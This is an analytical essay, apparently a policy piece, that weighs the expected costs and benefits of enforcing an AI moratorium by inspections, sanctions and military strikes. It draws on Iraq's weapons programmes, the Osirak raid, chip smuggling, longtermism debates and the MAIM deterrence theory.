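Engineers also limit how often safety equipment may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West give a standard scale with four levels. The strictest level allows a safety system to fail in at most 1 of every 10,000 emergencies in which it is needed, and the most lenient allows at most 1 in 10. The chance of a disaster is lower than these figures, because a disaster requires both an emergency and a failure.

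The formula shows why compulsion is reasonable at such low probabilities. Suppose a safety upgrade costs $10 million and halves the risk of an accident that would cost $200 billion. Its threshold is $10 million divided by $100 billion, or 1 in 10,000. The regulator can be fairly confident that the upgrade will work, and q is zero. Licenses and inspections for domestic AI companies could have a similarly low threshold if they removed a reasonable share of the risk and did not sacrifice too many benefits.

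Khlaaf and Myers West would probably object to this use of Starr. They regard the existential risks of AI as speculative, and they argue that democratic deliberation, not the judgment of AI technologists, should determine how much risk people must bear. They also report that Starr associated autocracies with treating the social cost of an accident as simply proportional to the expected harm, which makes the decision "rather automatic". The threshold formula is similar, since it gives equal weight to a death from AI and a death in a war. A democracy might reasonably give more weight to deaths it causes by attacking than to deaths it fails to prevent. If it counted deaths in the war double, the threshold for the strike that removes 20% of the risk would rise from 6.25% to 12.5%.

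### Adding future generations

These examples count only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, which some philosophers consider by far the greater loss. Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. UMBAU's *Philosophy Against the Present* quotes Bostrom's "most conservative" figure of 10^16 future human lives on Earth, which leaves out space colonies and digital minds. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

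If 10^16 lives are at stake instead of 8 billion, the thresholds fall towards zero. The trillion-dollar inspection system would be worthwhile at a baseline risk of one in a billion. The nearly useless strike on a nuclear-armed state, which no probability could justify before, would be justified at a risk of one in a million. With larger estimates of the number of future lives, the thresholds fall further, until almost any measure that reduces the risk of extinction at all seems justified.

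But a war could also end humanity's future, so the threshold has a minimum however large L is. Let e be the chance that a war, once started, leads to extinction. When L is so large that only extinction matters, the strike reduces the chance of extinction by p × r and increases it by q × e, so p* is q × e / r. If q is 10% and e is 1%, the threshold is 0.5% for a strike that removes 20% of the risk and 10% for one that removes 1%. Both are far above one in a million. Counting future generations when assessing AI but not when assessing war therefore makes the threshold far too low.

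### Bostrom's last resort

The argument for using force against a dangerous technology is older than the debate over AI moratoria. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) asked readers to imagine that a laboratory has just built a nanotechnology device that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. People could use such devices to make self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere, and a defense against those machines would be much harder to build. In this scenario, most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have the same device, and somebody will eventually release the machines.

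Bostrom thought most countries would agree to strict controls until a defense was ready. He argued that the others should be pressured to join, by force or the threat of force if persuasion failed. He considered a country's decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody. Like Yudkowsky two decades later, he wanted such cases discussed publicly in advance, because the first demonstration of the danger might end the world.

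His conditions are fairly strict. He considered a case in which inaction would "with high probability" lead to an existential catastrophe and in which stopping the spread of the technology was the only option, so both p and r are high by assumption. He added that the intervention should be no greater than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked. He called such intervention preemptive, although much of it would be preventive. He did not propose using force against AI developers. In the same paper he recommended getting superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could help reduce other risks.

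Bostrom's paper also offers a general rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Applying it to a strike requires comparing p × r with q × e and ignoring everything else, including a war that kills a billion people but leaves survivors who can rebuild. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, and wrote that there are clearly moral objectives other than preventing the end of humanity.

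### The warning about Germany

The mathematician Olle Häggström invented an example to show what could happen if a government took Bostrom's arithmetic literally. The CIA tells the American president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. Nobody knows who or where this person is. A president who multiplied that small probability by the vast number of future lives at stake might decide to destroy all of Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström found this prospect alarming.

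The example depends entirely on counting future generations. About 84 million people live in Germany. A one-in-a-million chance of losing the 8 billion people now alive is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so the attack would be monstrous even if we only compared the number of lives lost. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the same chance is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than 100 times Germany's population, and the comparison favors the attack.

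Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on existential risk, thinks this danger is real. Torres criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an essay for Current Affairs (2021), Torres argues that longtermists reduce morality to a numbers game and give themselves a "moral excuse" to downplay future atrocities. In an interview with Farsight, Torres applied the warning to AI, saying that people who see artificial general intelligence as a threat to civilization would consider almost any sacrifice acceptable if it helps to prevent it.

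Singer discusses this point in *The Hinge of History* (2021), a column republished by Common Dreams (2021). He credits Torres with the observation that a focus on extinction can make every other problem seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves humanity's chances of survival. He compares this to how Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. Singer says he does not suspect present advocates of condoning atrocities, but notes that Marx also never contemplated a reign of terror in his name.

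The comparison with Marx is a warning about what leaders may do in pursuit of a goal of unlimited value, especially when they estimate the probabilities themselves. It doesn't show that extinction is unlikely or that future people don't matter. Singer advises preferring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now and in the near future. A halt to AI development might meet that standard. Scher and colleagues argue that it would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability. A strike that risks a nuclear war would be much harder to justify on these grounds.

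Torres's critics say that longtermists have not made the claims Torres attributes to them. Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* says that Torres quotes selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but leaves out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. This correction is fair to what Bostrom wrote, but it doesn't settle what a government would do if it adopted the reasoning without the qualification.

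### Can the calculation be kept within limits?

In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021), Haydn Belfield points out that the Germany example is an old objection to all forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. He argues that longtermism does not depend on consequentialism, since people can care about future generations for other reasons. That is true, but then the restraint has to come from something other than the calculation.

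Many people find it in side constraints, which are moral rules against doing certain things even when the expected results are good. A rule against deliberately killing innocent people would forbid the attack on Germany however many future lives were at stake. It's less clear that the rule would forbid a conventional strike on a data center, where the attacker aims to destroy hardware and any deaths are a side effect.

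Another way to restrain the calculation is to ignore very small probabilities. In a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a reward so large that, when you multiply it by its probability, you ought to pay. Most people would refuse, and a rule that treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero would let them do so consistently.

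The right cutoff is hard to choose. A driver's chance of dying on a short trip is well below one in a million, yet wearing a seat belt is sensible. Whether a danger falls below the cutoff can also depend on how someone divides it up. If each of 10,000 small clusters had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a government that ignored every such chance would ignore a total risk of about 1%. Capping L avoids this problem, because small risks still add up, but somebody has to defend the cap.

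The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the stakes are smaller than they look. In a simple model he takes from Ord, every century of human existence is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would prevent a 20% chance of losing those five centuries, a gain worth one century. If the risk is 1%, eliminating it would prevent a 1% chance of losing a hundred centuries, which is also worth one century. A higher estimate of the risk does not make reducing it more valuable, because it also means that humanity has a shorter future to lose.

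If each century adds about 10 billion lives, five centuries add 50 billion, which is much more than 8 billion but still far below 10^16. The threshold for the strike that removes 20% of the risk would fall from 6.25% to 1%, and the nearly useless strike would still need a baseline risk of 20%.

Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying the same. Advocates of a moratorium could reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity would be much safer once it had learned to control superintelligence, so surviving this century might lead to a very long future. But the later risk would have to be extremely low. Even at 1% a century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. People who expect astronomical numbers of future lives are therefore making a very optimistic assumption about the world after AI, and they need evidence for it as well as for the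 danger now.

Belfield also replies that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, might lower the risk by 1 to 10%. Scher and colleagues use a 10% risk for AI alone. At 10%, the expected loss is 800 million people alive today, which is enough to justify expensive precautions without counting anyone in the future. Most advocates of a moratorium therefore don't need the argument that some critics accuse them of making, which inflates a negligible risk by counting imaginary future people.

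A coalition may still face tiny probabilities when it decides what to do about a small site. Suppose the suspected data center is a server room with a few hundred chips, and the chance that it would build superintelligence when nobody else would have is 1 in 1,000 instead of 30%. With the other three probabilities unchanged, a strike would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.006 percentage points. If only living people count, that would save 480,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the 100 million expected deaths from the war. Adding 10^16 future lives to L makes the strike look justified, because the expected lives saved become 6,000 times the expected deaths from the war. But if the war had even a 1% chance of ending humanity, the strike would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, about 17 times as much as it removed.

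## Would coercion reduce the risk?

A coercive measure can be justified only if it removes enough of the risk, and the share it removes (r) is hard to know in advance. No state has forced another to give up an AI project. The closest evidence comes from governments' attempts to stop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs through inspections, sanctions and bombing, sometimes all in the same country.

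### What inspectors found and missed in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new commission, UNSCOM, had the right to go anywhere without notice, take samples, copy documents and interview scientists. According to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, the inspectors oversaw the destruction of thousands of chemical weapons and hundreds of tons of chemical agents.

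The inspectors also missed a great deal. Iraq had built a biological weapons factory called Al Hakam, which had produced botulinum toxin since 1989 and anthrax since 1990. Before the first biological inspectors arrived in August 1991, Iraqi staff cleaned the production sites, removed the records and prepared cover stories. The inspectors who visited Al Hakam that September noticed its air defenses, its bunkers and its implausible business plan. But their samples tested negative, and the plant lacked the safety equipment they thought biological weapons work required. They didn't establish what the plant was for until 1995.

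Iraq greatly expanded the Al Hakam plant's capacity between 1992 and 1994, according to *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a report by the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Iraq admitted the plant's purpose in July 1995, after inspectors had tried to account for the bacterial growth media it had imported. A senior general defected the next month, and Iraq then handed over many of the documents it had hidden. Foreign intelligence had been little help with the biological program. None of the sites that governments named to the inspectors belonged to it, and none of the tips concerned the three factories that the inspectors had failed to recognize.

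Inspection worked better as a deterrent. Iraq secretly continued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them once permanent monitoring was running, and returned to banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC had an interest in praising UN inspections, but the Iraq Survey Group similarly judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and never resumed production, and that its nuclear program had decayed.

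The Project on Defense Alternatives points out that more than 2,000 inspections in Iraq found no hidden stores of weapons, yet neither UN commission could certify that all the weapons were gone. Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly and kept few records, and in 2003 governments mistook the gaps in the records for evidence of hidden weapons.

Over twelve years, inspections helped remove most of the danger from Iraq's weapons programs. But inspectors took four years to identify the main biological weapons factory, even with extraordinary powers and sanctions on the country. An AI project might finish in less time. Future inspectors would probably have weaker powers, too. UNMOVIC warns in its compendium that the right to go anywhere at any time came from a war and is unlikely to be a model for later inspections.

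### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a peacetime version of this right, called the challenge inspection. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention in the early years.

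Syria is a more troubling example. A week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

Governments have understandable reasons not to request challenge inspections, and these would also apply to inspections of data centers. A request can reveal what their spies know, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. The accuser may also expect a demand for an inspection in return. MIRI's draft treaty would make challenge inspections even harder to start, because its council would have to approve each one, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless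 the council blocks it. Challenge inspections alone would probably remove little of the risk, so most of the reduction would have to come from routine monitoring of known sites.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating also exposes military secrets (discussed in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Iraq's behavior fits this explanation. UNMOVIC lists fear of foreign spying among the likely reasons for Iraqi concealment, and the Project on Defense Alternatives mentions reputable reports that information from the inspections reached foreign intelligence agencies.

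Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to monitor than most military technology, because a project would need the very largest data centers and a state could keep these separate from its military computers. They acknowledge that better algorithms might change this. But a training run at the draft treaty's limit requires only a few hundred chips, so their description already fits such a project poorly.

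### Chips can be counted, but models can be copied

UNMOVIC found biological weapons harder to verify than missiles. Some missile parts have no permitted use, so inspectors can count them. But fermenters have many ordinary uses, and a single vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock. Inspectors could never account for every vial that Iraq might have kept.

AI resembles both. Inspectors can count chips, and production records could reveal missing ones, much as import records helped expose Al Hakam. A trained model is more like the vial, because anyone with a copy of its weights can make another. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once one exists, enforcers would have to control the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

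Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful as algorithms improved. In three months, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored can perform about 5 × 10^22 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years that many operations could train a model as capable as one that takes about 1.4 × 10^24 operations today, which is above the treaty's absolute limit.

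Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress. They think their proposed restrictions on research are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview these people and protect whistleblowers. Interviews were useful in Iraq even though officials coached the witnesses. Inspectors could use contradictions between the witnesses' accounts to decide where to look next, but they were looking for factories and weapons as well as ideas.

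Detection is useful only if there is time to act on it. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with a large stock of chips might break the agreement and build superintelligence before others could stop it. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could increase the time this would take to a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use. Among countries that cooperate, routine inspection could plausibly remove most of the risk from large projects in the early years of a moratorium. After that, it would remove a smaller share of the risk unless the restrictions on research held.

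### Do sanctions work?

The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, counts them as successful about a third of the time. For the 1990 edition, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott collected 115 cases going back to the First World War. They rated how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, each on a scale of 1 to 4, and multiplied the two ratings. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, which 40 cases reached.

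Robert Pape reexamined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only 5 as successes. Of the other 35, he concluded that force had settled 18, the target had made no concession in 8, 6 were trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions of the relevant kind, and 3 were impossible to judge. This lowered the success rate from about 35% to about 4%. Elliott replied that Pape's test was too narrow, because governments often use sanctions together with force rather than in place of it.

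Much of this dispute is about what sanctions can do alone. The draft treaty would back them with the threat of force, so Pape's 4% may be too pessimistic. The higher figure may be too optimistic, because it includes many modest demands, and giving up superintelligence would be a major concession for a government that expected to gain wealth and power from it. Neither percentage is an estimate of r, because sanctions can weaken a government's program even if it refuses every demand.

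In Iraq, for example, UN sanctions helped to restrain Saddam Hussein for years without changing his ambitions, although it is impossible to separate their effect from that of the inspectors and the threat of attack. The Iraq Survey Group found that his main goal from 1991 to 2003, apart from staying in power, was to get the sanctions lifted, and that he avoided restarting weapons programs partly because discovery would have ruined his chances. He still wanted to rebuild the programs once the sanctions were gone, and he was weakening the sanctions in the meantime. Iraq earned about $11 billion outside the approved channels, mostly through trade agreements with other governments, and by the end of 1999 it was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

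Controls on equipment have a similarly mixed record. In Iraq, their effect depended on whether the country had a substitute. When it tried to buy large fermenters for Al Hakam in 1988, foreign suppliers could not get export licenses. Iraq took fermenters from a veterinary laboratory instead and was making botulinum toxin the next year. It had no substitute for the special dryers it also failed to obtain, and said that lacking them kept its work on dried anthrax from progressing.

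The most advanced AI chips have few substitutes, but people can smuggle them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone chips such as the H100 are portable. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Commercial interests can also lead governments to loosen their own export controls. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

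American export controls have probably held China back. By one estimate, China has only about 14% of the world's AI computing power, including imported, smuggled and remotely rented chips. But keeping a rival behind is much easier than keeping it below a moratorium's limit. If the 140,000 smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, they would be more than 400 times the number a developer needs to reach the draft treaty's training limit in three months. A worldwide register of chips would make smuggling harder, and a small country would have less money and fewer contacts than China. Even so, export controls would have to become far stricter to remove much of the risk from a determined holdout.

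### What bombing did to nuclear programs

Air strikes are a more direct way to stop a project, at least for a while. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking the programs of highly autocratic countries, countries they had already fought and countries whose foreign policy interests differed from their own.

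The study explains who gets attacked rather than how well the attacks work. It also shows why averages drawn from the record are a poor guide compared with individual cases. States choose their targets, and most of the actual attacks in the period took place in a few conflicts: the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the campaigns against Iraq.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed Iraq's nuclear program from new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that the raid had mixed effects, although people often call it a clear success because Iraq never built a bomb. The raid forced Iraq to take a slower, more difficult technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being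 able to build a nuclear weapon.

Her finding undermines the usual argument that the raid reduced the risk because it destroyed the reactor. An attacker can destroy a visible project and cause the government to start a larger one that is harder to find. The finding does not prove that the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely, since nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 went better for the attacker. Syria had been building the reactor with North Korean help and is not known to have rebuilt it. A country that depends on foreign experts for its only reactor has much less to rebuild with than one that has trained its own. Civil war broke out less than four years later, so it is unclear how long the delay would have lasted in peacetime.

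Official estimates of how long an attack will delay a program can differ widely, even when the targets are known. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated the setback at a few months. On July 2, the Pentagon estimated one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

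The bombing also made the program harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 1, 2026, the United States was attacking Iran again, in Operation Epic Fury, so we cannot observe how quickly Iran would have recovered from the first campaign.

Attackers can also bomb the wrong places. During the 1991 Gulf War, according to UNMOVIC, the coalition hit only one of the five main sites in Iraq's biological weapons program. It did not bomb the Al Hakam factory because it did not know what the factory was, but it did bomb a baby milk factory that it suspected was a weapons site. A small AI project in an ordinary server room could be just as hard to recognize.

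### How long would a strike on AI hardware delay a project?

One simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware estimates that they would likely delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. It starts from forecasts of each country's computing power and of how quickly algorithms will improve, then removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later the country would reach superintelligence.

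In the scenarios examined, destroying up to 90% of a country's existing AI computing power did little to delay superintelligence, because the industry is growing so fast that new chips would soon replace the old ones. Destroying chip factories as well had a larger effect, especially if it happened early, before the country had installed most of the chips it needed. The largest delays came from continuing to destroy 90% of all new computing power month after month, which amounts to a long war. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years.

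The country under attack could also adapt. If its government gave 90% of the surviving chips to the leading developer, and all of them were used for research, the country could recover nearly all the time lost in a large attack. After a weaker attack, the leading developer might have more computing power than before.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulated government keeps building as fast as it planned, whatever the cost, although real investors might not want to pay for data centers that an enemy keeps bombing. The simulation also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. If that is wrong, hardware would matter more and the delays could be longer. The simulated attackers destroy only hardware, so the researchers and their knowledge survive.

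The simulation models two rich rivals in an open race, each able to buy or make more chips. Under a moratorium, by contrast, a small holdout facing worldwide export controls might need many years to replace a destroyed cluster. Strikes and export controls together would therefore remove more of the risk than either would alone, provided that the coalition had found all the chips.

Even a weaker state can physically damage the data centers of one of the world's largest technology companies. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed damage to the buildings, interrupted power and water damage from the fire-suppression systems.

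An outage at one data center is weak evidence about how long a strike could hold up an AI project. A cloud company can move much of its customers' work to other data centers, and a developer who has saved a partly trained model can resume training on other chips. The outage causes a long delay only if the owner has no computing capacity available elsewhere.

### When is a delay worth having?

A delay lowers the risk if something useful happens before it ends. Suppose a project would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike delays it by two years. If safety researchers use the time to find better methods, and the project adopts them, the chance might fall to 18%, a tenth less than before. But a government that has just been bombed may be unwilling to adopt its attackers' safety methods.

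The targeted state might instead rebuild in secret, put its military in charge and skip safety tests to make up for lost time. If that raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%, the share of the risk removed would be −25%. A strike that makes catastrophe more likely can't be justified as a way to prevent it, however high the baseline risk was.

The government might also fall, lose interest or join the moratorium during the two years. If the chance of this was 30%, and the danger from the project otherwise stayed the same, r would be 30%. Attackers can't count on such luck, but it does happen. Iraq was close to a bomb ten years after the attack on Osirak, and UN inspectors got in only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

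Other developers also have to remain stopped during the delay. Delaying one company by two years achieves almost nothing if a competitor is six months behind it. Research has to stop too, because if the computation needed kept falling to a third each year, the project would need only a ninth of the original hardware after two years, which would be much easier to hide. A strike would therefore mostly postpone the danger if it came during an open race, but might remove a good part of it during an effective moratorium.

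### Shared belief and the last holdouts

If governments agreed about the danger, they might need very little force. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents governments with a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none.

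A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x can expect 10x points from restraint and 1 + x from racing. Restraint is better if x is above one ninth, about 11%. With these numbers, even mediocre inspections could provide enough trust. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that understood the situation would rarely need to enforce a treaty, and that the prospect of war might be "enforcement enough". They contrast this view with Yudkowsky's call for air strikes.

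Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care most about survival. A race would then be dangerous even if the system could be controlled, because a rival might attack before it was finished, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and their argument does not require governments to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

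The conclusion changes for a government that doesn't believe in the danger and cares mainly about the prize. Suppose it values being the only one to build superintelligence at 12 points instead of 2. Racing now gives it 1 + 11x, which is more than 10x at any level of trust. Better inspections won't persuade it to stop, since it would prefer to race even if it were certain that everyone else had stopped. The coalition would have to threaten it with an expected loss of more than 2 points or offer it something worth as much. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

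Coercion is easiest to apply to governments that need little persuading to forgo superintelligence. Those that expect the most from it are harder to coerce because they have reason to endure sanctions, hide their chips and rebuild after an attack. They may also take the pressure as proof that the technology is valuable and that the enforcing coalition wants it for itself.

Advocates of enforcement can reply that disagreement need not be so evenly spread. Once most governments accept the danger, there may be only a few holdouts, and they could account for most of the remaining risk. Scher and colleagues expect that a worried coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly every other country and could suppress AI development in the rest. Such a coalition could withhold chips far more effectively than the United States can alone. A small country with few chips and no powerful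 allies might give in to sanctions, and a strike on its only large cluster could set it back for years.

This is a good reply if the holdouts are small countries. It does not help if one of them is the United States or China, and Scher and colleagues say that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt as of mid-2025. Each has the money, researchers and chip industry to recover from an attack, and each could protect smaller countries that wanted to continue. Both governments would have to be persuaded by other means before coercion could remove much of the risk.

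## Could enforcement start a war?

Even an attack that sets an AI project back by years can do more harm than good if the other side fights back. The chance of a wider war, q, depends on the weapon and the target, and also on what the other side thinks the attacker wants.

### Two reasons to attack

A government might attack a foreign AI project because it fears that the project will lose control of a superintelligence and endanger everyone, including the attacker. Or it might fear that the project will keep control and use the superintelligence to dominate its rivals. The case for a moratorium rests mainly on the first fear, while much of the writing about the race between the United States and China concerns the second.

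The two fears depend on different probabilities. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, and would then have a 20% chance of losing control of it. The probability of a catastrophe from that project is 6%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival would use a superintelligence it controlled to dominate others, the probability of domination is 12%. If better safety research cut the chance of losing control to 10%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 3%, but the probability of domination would rise to 13.5%. A government that mainly fears domination might then become more willing to attack.

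The losses also differ, because most people would probably survive foreign domination, however terrible it might be. Suppose a government considers domination as bad as 500 million deaths. A strike with an expected toll of 100 million deaths that removed 20% of the risk of domination would then break even only if domination were otherwise certain. A high probability of extinction can't justify an attack whose real purpose is to preserve a country's position, though a government might be tempted to cite it.

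The target may be unable to tell whether the attacker fears a catastrophe or wants supremacy, since either motive could lead to the same strike. If the target thinks the attacker fears a catastrophe, it can shut down the project and expect the attacks to end. It has more reason to fight if it thinks the attacker wants supremacy, because giving in would leave it weaker when the next demand came. The best evidence of the attacker's motive is probably how it treats AI development at home. A government that has stopped its own large training runs, and let foreign inspectors confirm this, has much less to gain in the race by bombing another country's data center. One that attacks while its own companies continue training will look like a competitor, even if its fear of catastrophe is sincere.

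### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In their March 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) set out a theory of how this rivalry might work. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. In "Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI", Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider nuclear deterrence central to how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided total war.

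Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy on the Alignment Forum, the great powers are already approaching this situation. Besides predicting this standoff, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make it more stable. They suggest putting data centers far from cities, letting rivals see into them, and clearly communicating an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses.

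Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims. He assumes the United States is ahead and China is the potential attacker, but the logic would also hold if the roles were reversed. Each probability in the table assumes the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | 70% | Even a superintelligence might be unable to disable all of China's nuclear weapons |
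| China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | 60% | China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
| The United States would back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American leaders might think China was bluffing |

Delaney multiplies the three probabilities to estimate a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. He treats the claims as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response.

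Delaney's escalation ladder starts with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, continues through assassinations and conventional missile strikes, and ends with nuclear weapons. He considers each step much less likely than the one before. China would probably start near the bottom, which would give both sides time to negotiate. But his second claim requires only a six-month delay, so a successful cyberattack could make it true without a missile strike.

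### Would a rival know when to attack?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and finds no obvious threshold for an attack. Delaney replies that China has capable spies and that American companies probably can't keep their technical work secret from them. That is a good answer for current projects. But he concedes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development, and a government would need to predict those effects before deciding that a project was worth a war.

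The lack of a clear threshold also helps the leading state, which could expand its data centers and training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth fighting over. Delaney counters that a rival can show where its limits are by escalating gradually, and that uncertainty can deter, as when Russia limits its flights into NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get a plane shot down.

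The airspace comparison is only partly reassuring, because both sides can usually see where a plane is, but they may disagree about what a training run will produce. Gradual escalation also works as a signal only if the target knows who is responsible and why, so the target can't learn a saboteur's limits from covert sabotage that looks like an accident.

A strike may also come too late. Critics of MAIM point out that a state could reach superintelligence before its rivals attack, then use it to stop them. Delaney expects the decisive period to last months or years, long enough for a rival to notice, unless a sudden breakthrough shortens it. Even so, a government that fears missing its chance has reason to attack early, when it knows least about whether the project is dangerous.

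The leading state could protect its project from attack by moving chips underground or spreading a training run over many sites. According to Delaney, computing power is currently centralized enough to make this slow and expensive, so the rival might catch up in the meantime. The rival could also see these preparations as the start of a secret race and attack in response.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics who said AI is too different from nuclear weapons to compare the two. Delaney reports that they called the analogy loose and said the argument for MAIM doesn't depend on it. They may be right about the logic, but without the analogy they have less historical evidence that such a standoff could last for decades without a war.

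Making MAIM more stable can also make AI less secure. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker defenses would let rivals watch a project and sabotage it without missiles. But weaker defenses could also help criminals or terrorists steal a model, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

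### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the pressures that lead to preventive war and applies it to AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version from RAND, an American policy research organization, concludes that an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The newsletter Import AI quotes Burdette and Demelash as saying that the risk is especially high if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the state that develops and adopts AGI first.

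These conditions are about what leaders believe, and leaders could believe all of this about a project that was going to fail. To persuade governments that superintelligence is dangerous, advocates of a moratorium have to convince them that it would be extraordinarily powerful, but that may also make a rival's project seem worth attacking. Whether the belief leads to restraint or war may depend on whether governments can verify a halt.

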